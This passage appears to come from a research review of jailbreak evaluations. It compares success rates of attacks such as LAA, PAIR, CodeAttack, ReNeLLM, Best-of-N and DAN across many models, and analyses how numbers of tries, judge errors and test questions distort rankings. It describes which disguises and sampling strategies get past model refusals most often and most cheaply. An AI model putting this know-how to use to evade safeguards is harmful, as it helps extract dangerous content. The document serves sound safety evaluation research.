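Five of the attacks are searches. Three of them, LAA, GPTFuzz and PAIR, appeared in earlier sections. AutoDAN-Turbo has a language model build a library of attack strategies, and Best-of-N makes small random changes to the text until one version works. Another five attacks use no feedback from the target. CodeAttack sets a programming task, Flip reverses the text of the request, MultiJail translates the request and CipherChat encodes it. PAP has a language model rewrite the request using persuasion techniques that people have catalogued.

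ReNeLLM and DrAttack fall between hand-written and optimized prompts, because people designed the disguise but the attack revises it after a failure. ReNeLLM rewords the request and places it inside another task. ActorBreaker leads up to the request over a long conversation. The table gives the highest success rate in each group.

| Target model | Search | No feedback | Revised disguise | Conversation |
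|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LAA, 95.0% | MultiJail, 68.5% | ReNeLLM, 83.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LAA, 96.0% | PAP, 75.0% | ReNeLLM, 82.0% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | LAA, 97.0% | CodeAttack, 57.5% | ReNeLLM, 66.0% | 68.0% |
| Mistral 7B | LAA, 91.0% | CodeAttack, 73.0% | ReNeLLM, 91.0% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LAA, 99.0% | Flip, 80.5% | ReNeLLM, 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | LAA, 95.0% | CodeAttack, 80.0% | ReNeLLM, 81.0% | 64.5% |
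| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPTFuzz, 64.0% | PAP, 33.5% | ReNeLLM, 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | PAIR, 47.5% | CodeAttack, 69.5% | DrAttack, 49.0% | 73.0% |
| o1-mini | AutoDAN-Turbo, 19.5% | CodeAttack, 33.0% | ReNeLLM, 68.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AutoDAN-Turbo, 18.5% | CipherChat, 42.5% | ReNeLLM, 79.5% | 35.5% |

The best search beat the best method without feedback on seven of the ten models, but all seven wins came from LAA and GPTFuzz, which both start from hand-written templates. If the searches are limited to PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo and Best-of-N, the methods without feedback lead on seven models, tie on one and lose on Mistral 7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The methods without feedback have a small advantage in this comparison, because their best result comes from five methods and the best search result from only three. Even so, the result fits the CISPA data, where the best searches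 also started from hand-written prompts.

LAA succeeded on at least 91% of requests to six models, 5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none to the other three. CodeAttack's success rate stayed between 28% and 80% on every model, so its average of 54.6% was close to LAA's 57.7% and higher than PAIR's 50.2%. ReNeLLM had the highest average, 66.6%.

### Spread, stability and cost

Xu and colleagues call their framework Security Cube because it measures attacks, defences and judges together. One of its measures describes how an attack's success is spread across models. If *α*ᵢ is the success rate on model *i*, the concentration is

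Σᵢ (*α*ᵢ / Σⱼ *α*ⱼ)².

An attack that works equally well on all ten models scores 0.10, and one that works on a single model scores 1. CodeAttack and ActorBreaker scored 0.11. LAA scored 0.16, about the same as an attack that works equally well on six models and fails on the other four.

To measure stability, the team generated ten prompts with each attack for each of 12 questions and calculated the standard deviation of the results, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) when a share *p* of the tries succeeds. LAA averaged 0.03, CodeAttack 0.06, PAIR 0.31 and ReNeLLM 0.44. Low values mean consistent results, but not necessarily good ones, because ten failures give the same zero as ten successes. PAIR and ReNeLLM vary more because both depend on what a language model happens to write, so a single run is weak evidence of whether either can break a given request.

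Token use differed even more than success rates. On Llama 3 8B, LAA used about 444,000 tokens per request, PAIR 74,000, ReNeLLM 5,700 and CodeAttack 900. LAA's success rate on that model was almost 40 percentage points higher than CodeAttack's, but it used about 500 times as many tokens. An attacker could use the same number of tokens to try many variations of a template that needs few tokens per attempt, but the test did not include this.

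To test transfer, the team created prompts on four models and reused them on three others. LAA's prompts succeeded 43.4% of the time, PAP's 35.8%, ReNeLLM's 32.3%, PAIR's 28.4% and GPTFuzz's 7.8%. LAA and GPTFuzz had very different success rates even though both start from hand-written templates. The source models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the targets included smaller open models, and some attacks did better on the targets than on the models they were developed on.

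The team also tested five defences one at a time. They measured each by the relative fall in the success rate,

*ν* = (*α* − *α*′) / *α*,

where *α* and *α*′ are the rates without and with the defence. On Llama 3 8B, Llama Guard removed all of LAA's successes, 96% of GPTFuzz's and 93% of CodeAttack's, but none of PAIR's or AutoDAN-Turbo's. On Mistral 7B it removed 99% of LAA's successes and 25% of PAIR's. Filters caught template-based prompts more easily in the CISPA test too. A filter that reads the target's internal activations did better, stopping at least 96% of PAIR's successes on both models.

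### A second set of questions

HarmBench was public before most of the newer models came out, so their developers might have trained on it. To check, Xu and colleagues wrote new requests that overlapped little with HarmBench and repeated the attacks on nine of the models. The newer models still resisted better on the whole. LAA again succeeded most often on six of the nine, and ActorBreaker did on Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

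On these questions, the best search beat the best method without feedback on all nine models. The win on o1-mini is doubtful because AutoDAN-Turbo's rate is 66% in one of the paper's tables and 36% in another, while PAP reached 48%. Several rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral 7B also differ between tables.

Some individual results changed greatly. LAA rose from 0% to 74% on Qwen2.5-Max, and GPTFuzz fell from 88.5% to 12% on DeepSeek-V3. New wording alone seems unlikely to explain such large changes, so the models' online services or the test set-up may also have changed. Small differences between methods in this study therefore deserve little weight.

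The team also fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench to test the effect of exposure to its questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, GPTFuzz's success rate on HarmBench fell from 87.5% to 6% and LAA's from 96% to 72%, while PAIR's went from 51% to 50%. Averaged over all attacks and both models, the success rate fell by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26.1 on the new questions. Exposure to a public test set can therefore improve resistance to questions outside it too, but it may also change which attack looks strongest.

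### The same number of tries for plain requests

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, controlled more carefully for unequal numbers of tries. They sorted 19 attacks into families and gave every attack in a family the same number of queries per request. They also repeated the plain requests that many times, so each family has its own baseline. The test used 100 requests, HarmBench's judge and six models. A request counted as a success if any query worked.

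The number of queries still differs between attack families, from five for role-play templates to 80 for attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. The table gives a selection. In it, GCG and LAA use prompts computed on other models, because Luo and Han assume an attacker who sees only the target model's text output.

| Attack | Type | Queries | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average, six models | Plain requests, same queries |
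|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqBreak | Fixed disguise | 36 | 100% | 98% | 60% | 92.5% | 34.3% |
| CodeAttack | Fixed disguise | 36 | 100% | 97% | 24% | 86.7% | 34.3% |
| ReNeLLM | Revised disguise | 80 | 91% | 87% | 12% | 76.2% | 36.8% |
| LAA | Transferred search | 15 | 100% | 9% | 44% | 59.2% | 30.0% |
| GCG | Transferred search | 15 | 40% | 15% | 2% | 49.7% | 30.0% |
| Refusal suppression | Fixed rules | 5 | 46% | 38% | 8% | 49.5% | 22.7% |
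| GPTFuzz | Search | 80 | 79% | 34% | 1% | 49.2% | 36.8% |
| TAP | Search | 80 | 33% | 36% | 17% | 45.5% | 36.8% |
| Developer mode | Role-play | 5 | 59% | 0% | 0% | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| DAN | Role-play | 5 | 57% | 0% | 1% | 32.3% | 22.7% |
| AIM | Role-play | 5 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 23.3% | 22.7% |

SeqBreak, a template that hides the request in a structured format, beat TAP, an automated search, on every model with fewer than half the queries. This is the clearest result against ranking optimized prompts first. The query limits favoured TAP, so they can't explain SeqBreak's lead. However, testing a disguise template with 36 queries is not quite the same as testing a single fixed prompt, because some templates come in several variants and Luo and Han sampled the target's answers with deliberate randomness.

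Even refusal suppression, which Wei and colleagues had tested in 2023, added 26.8 percentage points to its baseline with only five queries, while TAP added 8.7 points with 80. Vicuna accounts for part of this gap, because it answered 98% of the plain requests at least once in 80 tries but only 75% of TAP's. Without Vicuna, TAP's gain is 15 points and refusal suppression's is 25.

On two newer commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all three role-play templates scored 0% or 1%, below the 7% and 5% for plain requests. Luo and Han attribute this to safety training against fixed personas. AIM also scored only 2% on GPT-3.5, though Chu and colleagues had measured 99% on an earlier version. On Llama 3, AIM failed on every request in the CISPA test but succeeded on 33% in Luo and Han's, which allowed five tries and used different requests and a different judge.

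### Old templates on newer models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, using 60 requests spread equally over six categories. The methods included DAN, PAIR, CodeAttack and Crescendo, which escalates a harmless conversation step by step. An answer counted as a success only if it fully met the original request. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models, especially within a family. Some small models also had low rates, because they couldn't follow complicated jailbreak instructions.

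Several methods did much worse than in their original papers. Huang and colleagues found that restating, splitting up or repeatedly revising a request can change its meaning, so the model answers a different and often milder question. This problem affects searches such as PAIR more than templates that repeat the request word for word.

The design also put search methods at a disadvantage. The team created one prompt per method and request, using Llama 2 or GPT-4o-mini, and sent it to all 12 models, so PAIR could not adapt to most of its targets. The results are good evidence that newer models resist existing prompts better, but weaker evidence of how they would fare against an attacker who searches on each new model. The team presents the rates for each model as a heat map and does not rank the families.

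Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, introduced a defence and attacked the undefended models for comparison. They reported the share of attacks that failed, so the success rates below are 100% minus their figures.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 43% | 8% | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 53% | 69% | 19% | 0% |
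| GCG | 40% | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cipher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| Translation | 78% | 86% | 99% | 29% | 1% |
| ReNeLLM | 63% | 97% | 73% | 70% | 31% |

AutoDAN beat AIM or tied with it at zero on four of the five models, but AIM was well ahead on Gemma 2. Translation beat both on all five. On Qwen3.5-9B, only ReNeLLM still worked often.

A model's size mattered as well as its age. Within the Qwen3 family, AIM succeeded on 88% of requests with the 4-billion-parameter model, 45% with the 14-billion-parameter model and 1% with the 32-billion-parameter model. ReNeLLM's success rate fell much less across the same three models, from 81% to 76% to 70%. A larger model may have learned to recognize the role-play template without learning to recognize requests hidden in other tasks.

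The cipher results for the three older models look doubtful. Xu and colleagues measured 14% for CipherChat on Qwen2.5-7B, but Dang and colleagues found 100%. Counting confused answers as failures to refuse could produce such a gap.

### Hand-written families compared with each other

Niloy and Rahaman's results show how much hand-written prompts vary, though they tested no searches. They ran 50 prompts from each of five families on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, sampling one answer per prompt. Phi-4, a Microsoft model that was also one of the targets, judged the first 500 characters of each answer. Answers it rated harmful or partly harmful counted as successes.

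| Target model | Plain request | Role-play | Hypothetical framing | Instruction override | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 62% | 94% | 36% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 2% | 82% | 6% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 6% | 66% | 8% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 14% | 56% | 4% | 56% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 6% | 32% | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6% | 26% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 18% | 2% | 64% |
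| All seven | 7.7% | 14.0% | 53.4% | 8.0% | 62.3% |

Mistral 7B accounts for much of role-play's 14.0%. On the other six models, role-play averaged 6.0%, compared with 1.3% for plain requests. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction, education or a thought experiment, did far better than assigning the model a persona. A study that uses DAN to represent all hand-written prompts would miss this difference.

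Most of the successes were partial. Phi-4 rated only 7.1% of the obfuscation answers fully harmful, or about 25 of 350. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated Phi-4's ratings against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. A better judge may rank the families in the same order, but 62.3% is not a reliable estimate of how often obfuscation produces usable answers.

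### Frontier models

In the largest of the recent tests, searches succeeded more often than hand-written prompts. Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and at least four had to agree that an answer was harmful.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
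|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The fixed templates included Base64, ciphers, splitting the request into pieces, DAN-style role-play and the format of a Wikipedia article. Their success rates count every attempt separately, while TAP's rate counts each request once, however many tries TAP makes. Counting by request for both hardly changes the result. If each of the 80 template successes on Opus 4.8 involved a different request, the six templates together succeeded on 1.0% of requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP. On Fable 5, the same calculation gives at most 0.2% for the templates.

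PAP makes one attempt per request and doesn't revise it based on the answer, yet on Fable 5.1 its success rate came within 1.2 percentage points of that of TAP, a search method. Most successful searches also needed only one or two rounds of revision. Much of the searches' success may therefore come from having a language model write a persuasive prompt for each request, with feedback adding less. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the jump in PAP's rate from Fable 5 may partly reflect better-written prompts. PAIR ran on only part of the request set.

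These results agree with Luo and Han's where the two tests overlap, despite the apparent contradiction. In Luo and Han's test, DAN scored 0% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4, and a Wikipedia template scored 5% and 0%. Luo and Han's most successful disguises, SeqBreak and CodeAttack, were not among Franco's six templates. These tests don't show whether such task-based disguises still work on Opus 4.8 or the Fable models.

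*aiXamine* (2026) reports a similar advantage for PAIR on models from other companies. It scores models from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models. GPT-5 scored 75 against PAIR, 98.8 against a set of fixed jailbreaks and 96.8 against ciphers. On the same three tests, Gemini 3 scored 20, 94.9 and 96.2, and Grok 4.1 scored 38, 99.1 and 97.1. Claude 4.5 resisted all three attacks, scoring 96 against PAIR and over 99 against the others. PAIR gets several tries at each request, which probably explains part of the difference.

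Long prompts make the comparison less clear. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) compared PAIR with three fixed methods that fill the model's context before making the request. One of these, many-shot jailbreaking, puts 256 examples of compliance in the prompt. He and Li averaged results on 50 requests from AdvBench and 80 from HarmBench.

| Target model | PAIR | Many-shot | PANDAS | NINJA |
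|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 15% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 44% | 35.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 68.5% | 58% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 1% |

PAIR led on three models and lost by a wide margin on the other two. The paper by He and Li introduces their own attack, which came first on all five, so they had no particular reason to get the best out of its rivals. They allowed PAIR 15 prompts per request instead of the 90 its inventors had used. PAIR's average also combines very different results from the test sets. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it succeeded on none of the AdvBench requests and on 30% of those from HarmBench, which used a different judge.

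### How far the tests agree

The studies differ too much to average their success rates. Even within one test, which method ranks first can depend on the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues found that PAP averaged 52.7% under one judge and 6.7% under another. The table therefore compares only the direction of each result.

| Study | Where optimized prompts led | Where they did not | Were the tests alike? |
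|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Over methods without feedback on 7 of 10 models | Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same requests and judge, but very different costs |
| Luo and Han | Over role-play on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | The best disguise template led or tied on all six models | Mostly, with a matching baseline for each family but different query limits |
| Huang and colleagues | No ranking of families | No ranking of families | Same requests and judge, but searches could not adapt to most targets |
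| Dang and colleagues | AutoDAN over AIM on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-32B | AIM over AutoDAN on Gemma 2, and translation over both on all five models shown | Partly, and the cipher results conflict with another study |
| Niloy and Rahaman | None tested | Obfuscation and hypothetical framing led among hand-written families | One answer per prompt, with an unvalidated judge |
| Franco | Over fixed templates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and narrowly over one-shot persuasion on Fable 5.1 | On none of the three models | Same judges, but more tries for searches |
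| *aiXamine* | PAIR over fixed jailbreaks and ciphers on GPT-5, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 and Claude 4.5 | On none of these four | Only partly, because PAIR revises its prompts |
| He and Li | PAIR over long fixed prompts on three models | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same requests, but a reduced limit for PAIR and a rival attack by the same team |

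## How attempts, judges and test questions change the ranking

Jailbreak tests produce different results partly because they allow different numbers of attempts, score the answers differently and use different questions. Any of these choices can change how the methods rank.

The effect of extra tries is simple to calculate. Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p* and all *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one success is

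1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If each try independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and about 98% for 392. The increase comes entirely from the extra tries, since the prompt is the same. Researchers call success on a single response *one-shot* and success on any of *K* responses *best-of-K*, but many papers report either one as attack success rate (ASR).

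The formula holds for one request at a time. If half the requests in a test set have *p* = 0.02 and the other half never succeed, the average is still 1%, but more tries cannot raise the success rate above 50%. Real success rates therefore grow more slowly with more tries than the average chance would suggest.

### One answer against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues critique a comparison in the paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings for picking words. The paper tested the method on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

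Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and a similar model judged it. GCG improved a suffix over 500 steps, but the team judged only one answer to the final suffix. If each answer to a request had a 1% chance of succeeding, the request would almost always count as a success for Generation Exploitation and almost never for GCG. The results would have been more comparable if the team had judged answers to 392 of the 500 suffixes GCG produced.

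The inventors also argued that some settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by drawing 49 answers to each request under every setting. On the same model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

This happens because a higher temperature spreads the chances of success more evenly across requests. If one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, the average is 20%, and 49 tries will succeed only on the first. If both succeed 20% of the time, the average is the same, but 49 tries will almost certainly succeed on both. On the smaller 7-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate also rose with temperature, so the settings may have an effect there beyond spreading the chances.

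The term "top-1" has more than one meaning. Chu and colleagues use it in a test where each request can have its own prompt, while the GPTFuzz team uses it for the success rate of the single best template across all requests.

### Repeating the plain request

Extra tries should help even an attacker who uses no jailbreak. In the CISPA study, plain questions had a success rate of 0.31 on Llama 2, based on one answer to each. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 160 questions to the same model 50 times each at a high temperature, counted a question as a success if any answer worked, and got a rate of 0.83. LAA, the best jailbreak in the CISPA study, scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

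The two figures come from different judges. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4, while the rerun used the classifier trained for Generation Exploitation. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two judges to agree on most answers, but later results from Nguyen and colleagues make that doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests 100 times, at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. The same classifier marked at least one answer as a success for 80% of the requests, a language model with stricter instructions did so for 50%, and an informal reading by one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%.

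Some of the answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. A higher temperature produces more such text, so the 0.83 is probably too high. But even 42% is a lot for a model that refused all 50 requests when asked once. Under the stricter judge, repeating the plain request also beat all eight jailbreaks that Nguyen and colleagues tried on Llama 2, the best of which reached 30%. However, those jailbreaks were allowed between one and 25 answers per request, compared with 100 for the plain request.

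Fifty samples are only roughly comparable to the 50 steps that Chu and colleagues allowed. They generated only the most likely answer to each candidate prompt. A search such as PAIR might revise its prompt up to 50 times before the final prompt and its single answer go to the final judge. Each revision depends on earlier failures, which can lead to a better prompt or to more variations on a bad idea, whereas samples of an unchanged request don't influence one another.

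With 50 samples, the final judge also has 50 chances to mistake a failure for a success, compared with only one when a search returns a single answer. The rerun is most comparable to Generation Exploitation, which also used 50 answers per question and scored 0.72 on Llama 2. AIM had one answer per question, so it should be compared with the one-answer baseline of 0.31.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the number and arrangement of tries. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64%, and DeepInception, a fixed template of stories within stories, scored 32%. But the rewriting attack had run five searches of up to five rounds each, while Vicuna had answered the template only once. When the researchers collected five answers to the template and limited the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds, the template rose to 66% and the rewriting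 attack fell to 16%.

Part of that fall may come from having one starting point instead of five, so the test doesn't isolate the number of answers.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

An attacker can make repetition more effective by changing the request slightly each time. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, randomly altered the capitalization and spelling of a request, sent it, and repeated this until an answer counted as harmful or the tries ran out. The method is closer to repeated sampling than to a search that improves its prompts, because it doesn't use failed attempts to choose the next change. Comparisons often list it among the searches nonetheless.

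The team used 159 requests from HarmBench and checked every apparent success by hand. With up to 10,000 tries per request, the method succeeded on 89% of requests on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each request once, unaltered, had worked 0.6% of the time on the Claude model and never on the Gemini model. On GPT-4o, most of the gain came in the first 100 tries, which reached 50% in a run that cost about $9.

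The random changes account for much of this. On GPT-4o, with 500 tries per request, the altered requests succeeded on 56% of the set, 22 times the rate for 500 unaltered copies. On the Claude and Gemini models, the altered requests succeeded 3.5 times as often as the copies. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any new jailbreak that gets many tries with Best-of-N, which is a harder baseline than plain repetition.

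A prompt that succeeds once in such a test may not be a reliable jailbreak. When Hughes and colleagues sent each of their successful text prompts another 100 times, the share of harmful answers averaged 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On GPT-4o, the success rate would fall from 89% to roughly 21% if each successful prompt had to work again on a single retry. This would matter to someone who wants a prompt to share with others, though perhaps not to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

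Hughes and colleagues fitted the growth in success with a power law,

−log(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ,

where *N* is the number of tries and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. Using only the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law. Both accounts fit the point that requests differ in difficulty. If every request had the same chance of success, the share still unbroken would shrink exponentially. Growth is slower because the easy requests fall first and leave the hard ones.

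Repeated attempts also combine well with other jailbreaks. A long prefix of 100 examples of compliance would look nearly useless in a one-shot test, since it succeeded on only 6.3% of requests when Hughes and colleagues used it alone on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But adding it to Best-of-N cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of computing between improving a prompt and sampling more answers to it. Adding this sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37% and made some of them up to about 100 times more efficient. Many common ways of optimizing a prompt hardly changed how harmful the answers were. Some of the success that studies credit to better prompts may therefore come from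 sampling more answers.

Researchers can report success for many different numbers of tries without repeating the experiment. If they store *M* answers to a request and *k* of them are successes, the chance that a random selection of *N* contains at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*),

where C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* answers from *M*. With two successes among 100 stored answers, ten tries would succeed 19% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this formula, warns that the answers must come from genuinely different attempts. If a fixed template goes 50 times to a model that always picks the most likely word, the result is 50 copies of one answer. Extra tries help a fixed template only if the model or its defences behave randomly, or if the attacker varies the text.

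### How a judge's errors change a ranking

Giving every method the same number of tries doesn't make a comparison fair if the judge makes different mistakes on different methods. Let *a* be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. For one answer per request, the expected result is

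expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two target models that both have a true ASR of 0.5 and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, the judge labels 76% of successes correctly and 16% of failures as successes, so the expected measured ASR is 0.46. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%, which gives 0.60. The second model looks much less safe, although attacks succeed equally often on both.

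The same errors can put the weaker of two attacks first. If an attack with a true rate of 0.40 meets the first set of error rates, it scores 0.40. An attack with a true rate of 0.30 that meets the second set scores 0.48. Researchers who know the error rates can work backwards with

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which turns the 0.48 back into 0.30. But they would need to measure the error rates separately for each attack and each model, and few studies do.

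Reversals like this also occur in published results. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an example from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored their own jailbreak with two judges. Under a judge that follows simple rules, its success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku looked like the safer model only under the first judge.

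### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with three judges. The first looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. The second is the classifier from the Generation Exploitation study. The third is Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, with instructions to rate how specific and convincing each answer is. The next table averages the results over Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests for each model.

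| Attack | Answers from the target per request | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | Up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | Up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 1, after 250 search steps | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
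| AutoDAN | 1, after 100 search steps | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Plain request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna answers that had gone to the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone.

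Under the third judge, persuasion and nested fiction both beat GCG and PAIR, and a single answer to a fixed template did about as well as AutoDAN's search. This is evidence against ranking optimized prompts first, but the limits on attempts weaken it. PAIR had up to nine prompts per request, though its inventors had allowed 90, and GCG ran for 250 steps, half as many as in the Generation Exploitation comparison. Persuasion was scored on the best of five answers.

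The third judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search, so the final scores are not fully independent of the attacks. The team hadn't checked its accuracy against human labels, which is also true of the judge that Niloy and Rahaman used. Qwen3-30B counted 56 successes for DeepInception across the three models, while the classifier counted none, so it isn't simply the strictest of the three judges. Without human labels for the individual answers, nobody can tell whether Qwen3-30B or the classifier was wrong.

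### Checking judges against people

The instructions for that third judge come from StrongREJECT, a test that Souly, Lu and colleagues designed because published success rates seemed too high (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024). Yong and colleagues, for instance, had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent.

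StrongREJECT gives each answer a score of

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores zero, and so does a willing answer with nothing specific or convincing in it.

To test the judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks, then compared each judge's scores with the median human rating for 1,361 request-answer pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overrated answers by 0.48 on average, PAIR's original judge by 0.15, and StrongREJECT and the HarmBench judge by about 0.01 each.

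A judge that overrates every jailbreak equally would still rank them correctly, so Souly and colleagues also compared each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.85 for StrongREJECT, 0.82 for HarmBench and 0.25 for PAIR's judge. For the search for refusal phrases it was −0.39, so this method tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher. Older rankings that rely on refusal phrases are therefore poor evidence of which jailbreak produces the most harmful answers.

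Even the better judges disagree. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored about 5.3 million answers with both the HarmBench judge and a small model trained on StrongREJECT scores. The HarmBench judge consistently reported more successes, but the gap depended on the attack and reached 25 percentage points. A gap that large could easily change the ranking of attacks with similar success rates.

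*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six judges in September 2026. The best, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions, scores the answer to each and combines the scores. On 400 labelled answers to attacks that included GCG, LAA and PAIR, it wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failures. A second set of 330 answers contained no outright refusals, and people had judged only 73 of them successful. On this set, the JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time. Rejecting every answer would have given 78% agreement, and more than a third of the answers this judge accepted were failures.

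StrongREJECT came second on both sets, using a model from the same Qwen family that Nguyen and colleagues had used, which gives some indirect support to their third judge. However, almost all the judges in the comparison ran on the same underlying model, so the CISPA judge ran without GPT-4 and may have done worse than in the original study. The answers were all in English, and the team that built JADES also built the first set of labels.

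False positives also add up over many tries, as they do in a search that stops at the first positive verdict. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, independently each time, it will accept at least one of 392 failed answers about 98% of the time. An attack that works 1% of the time would get the same score with a perfect judge, so a best-of-392 score alone can't show whether the attack occasionally works or the judge occasionally errs. Beyer and colleagues recommend reading the apparent successes by hand, especially for attacks with many tries, as the Best-of-N team did.

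### When the jailbreak spoils the answer

A judge may overrate a jailbreak that leaves the model willing to help but no longer able to. To separate willingness from ability, Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it not to refuse. Since Dolphin would answer anyway, any difference in scores had to come from the quality of the answers. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied.

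In both tests, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models also tended to make the answers worse. Unusual encodings seemed to harm answer quality especially. Obfuscation's scores therefore drop more than those of other families when a study rates the answers instead of counting missing refusals.

The team then scored the same jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests. PAIR and PAP, which both use a language model to write the prompts, did best. On GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak scored 0.74 out of 1, and most scored below 0.3. Two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Trying many jailbreaks on each request and counting only the best result again raised the score, to 0.95 on GPT-4o.

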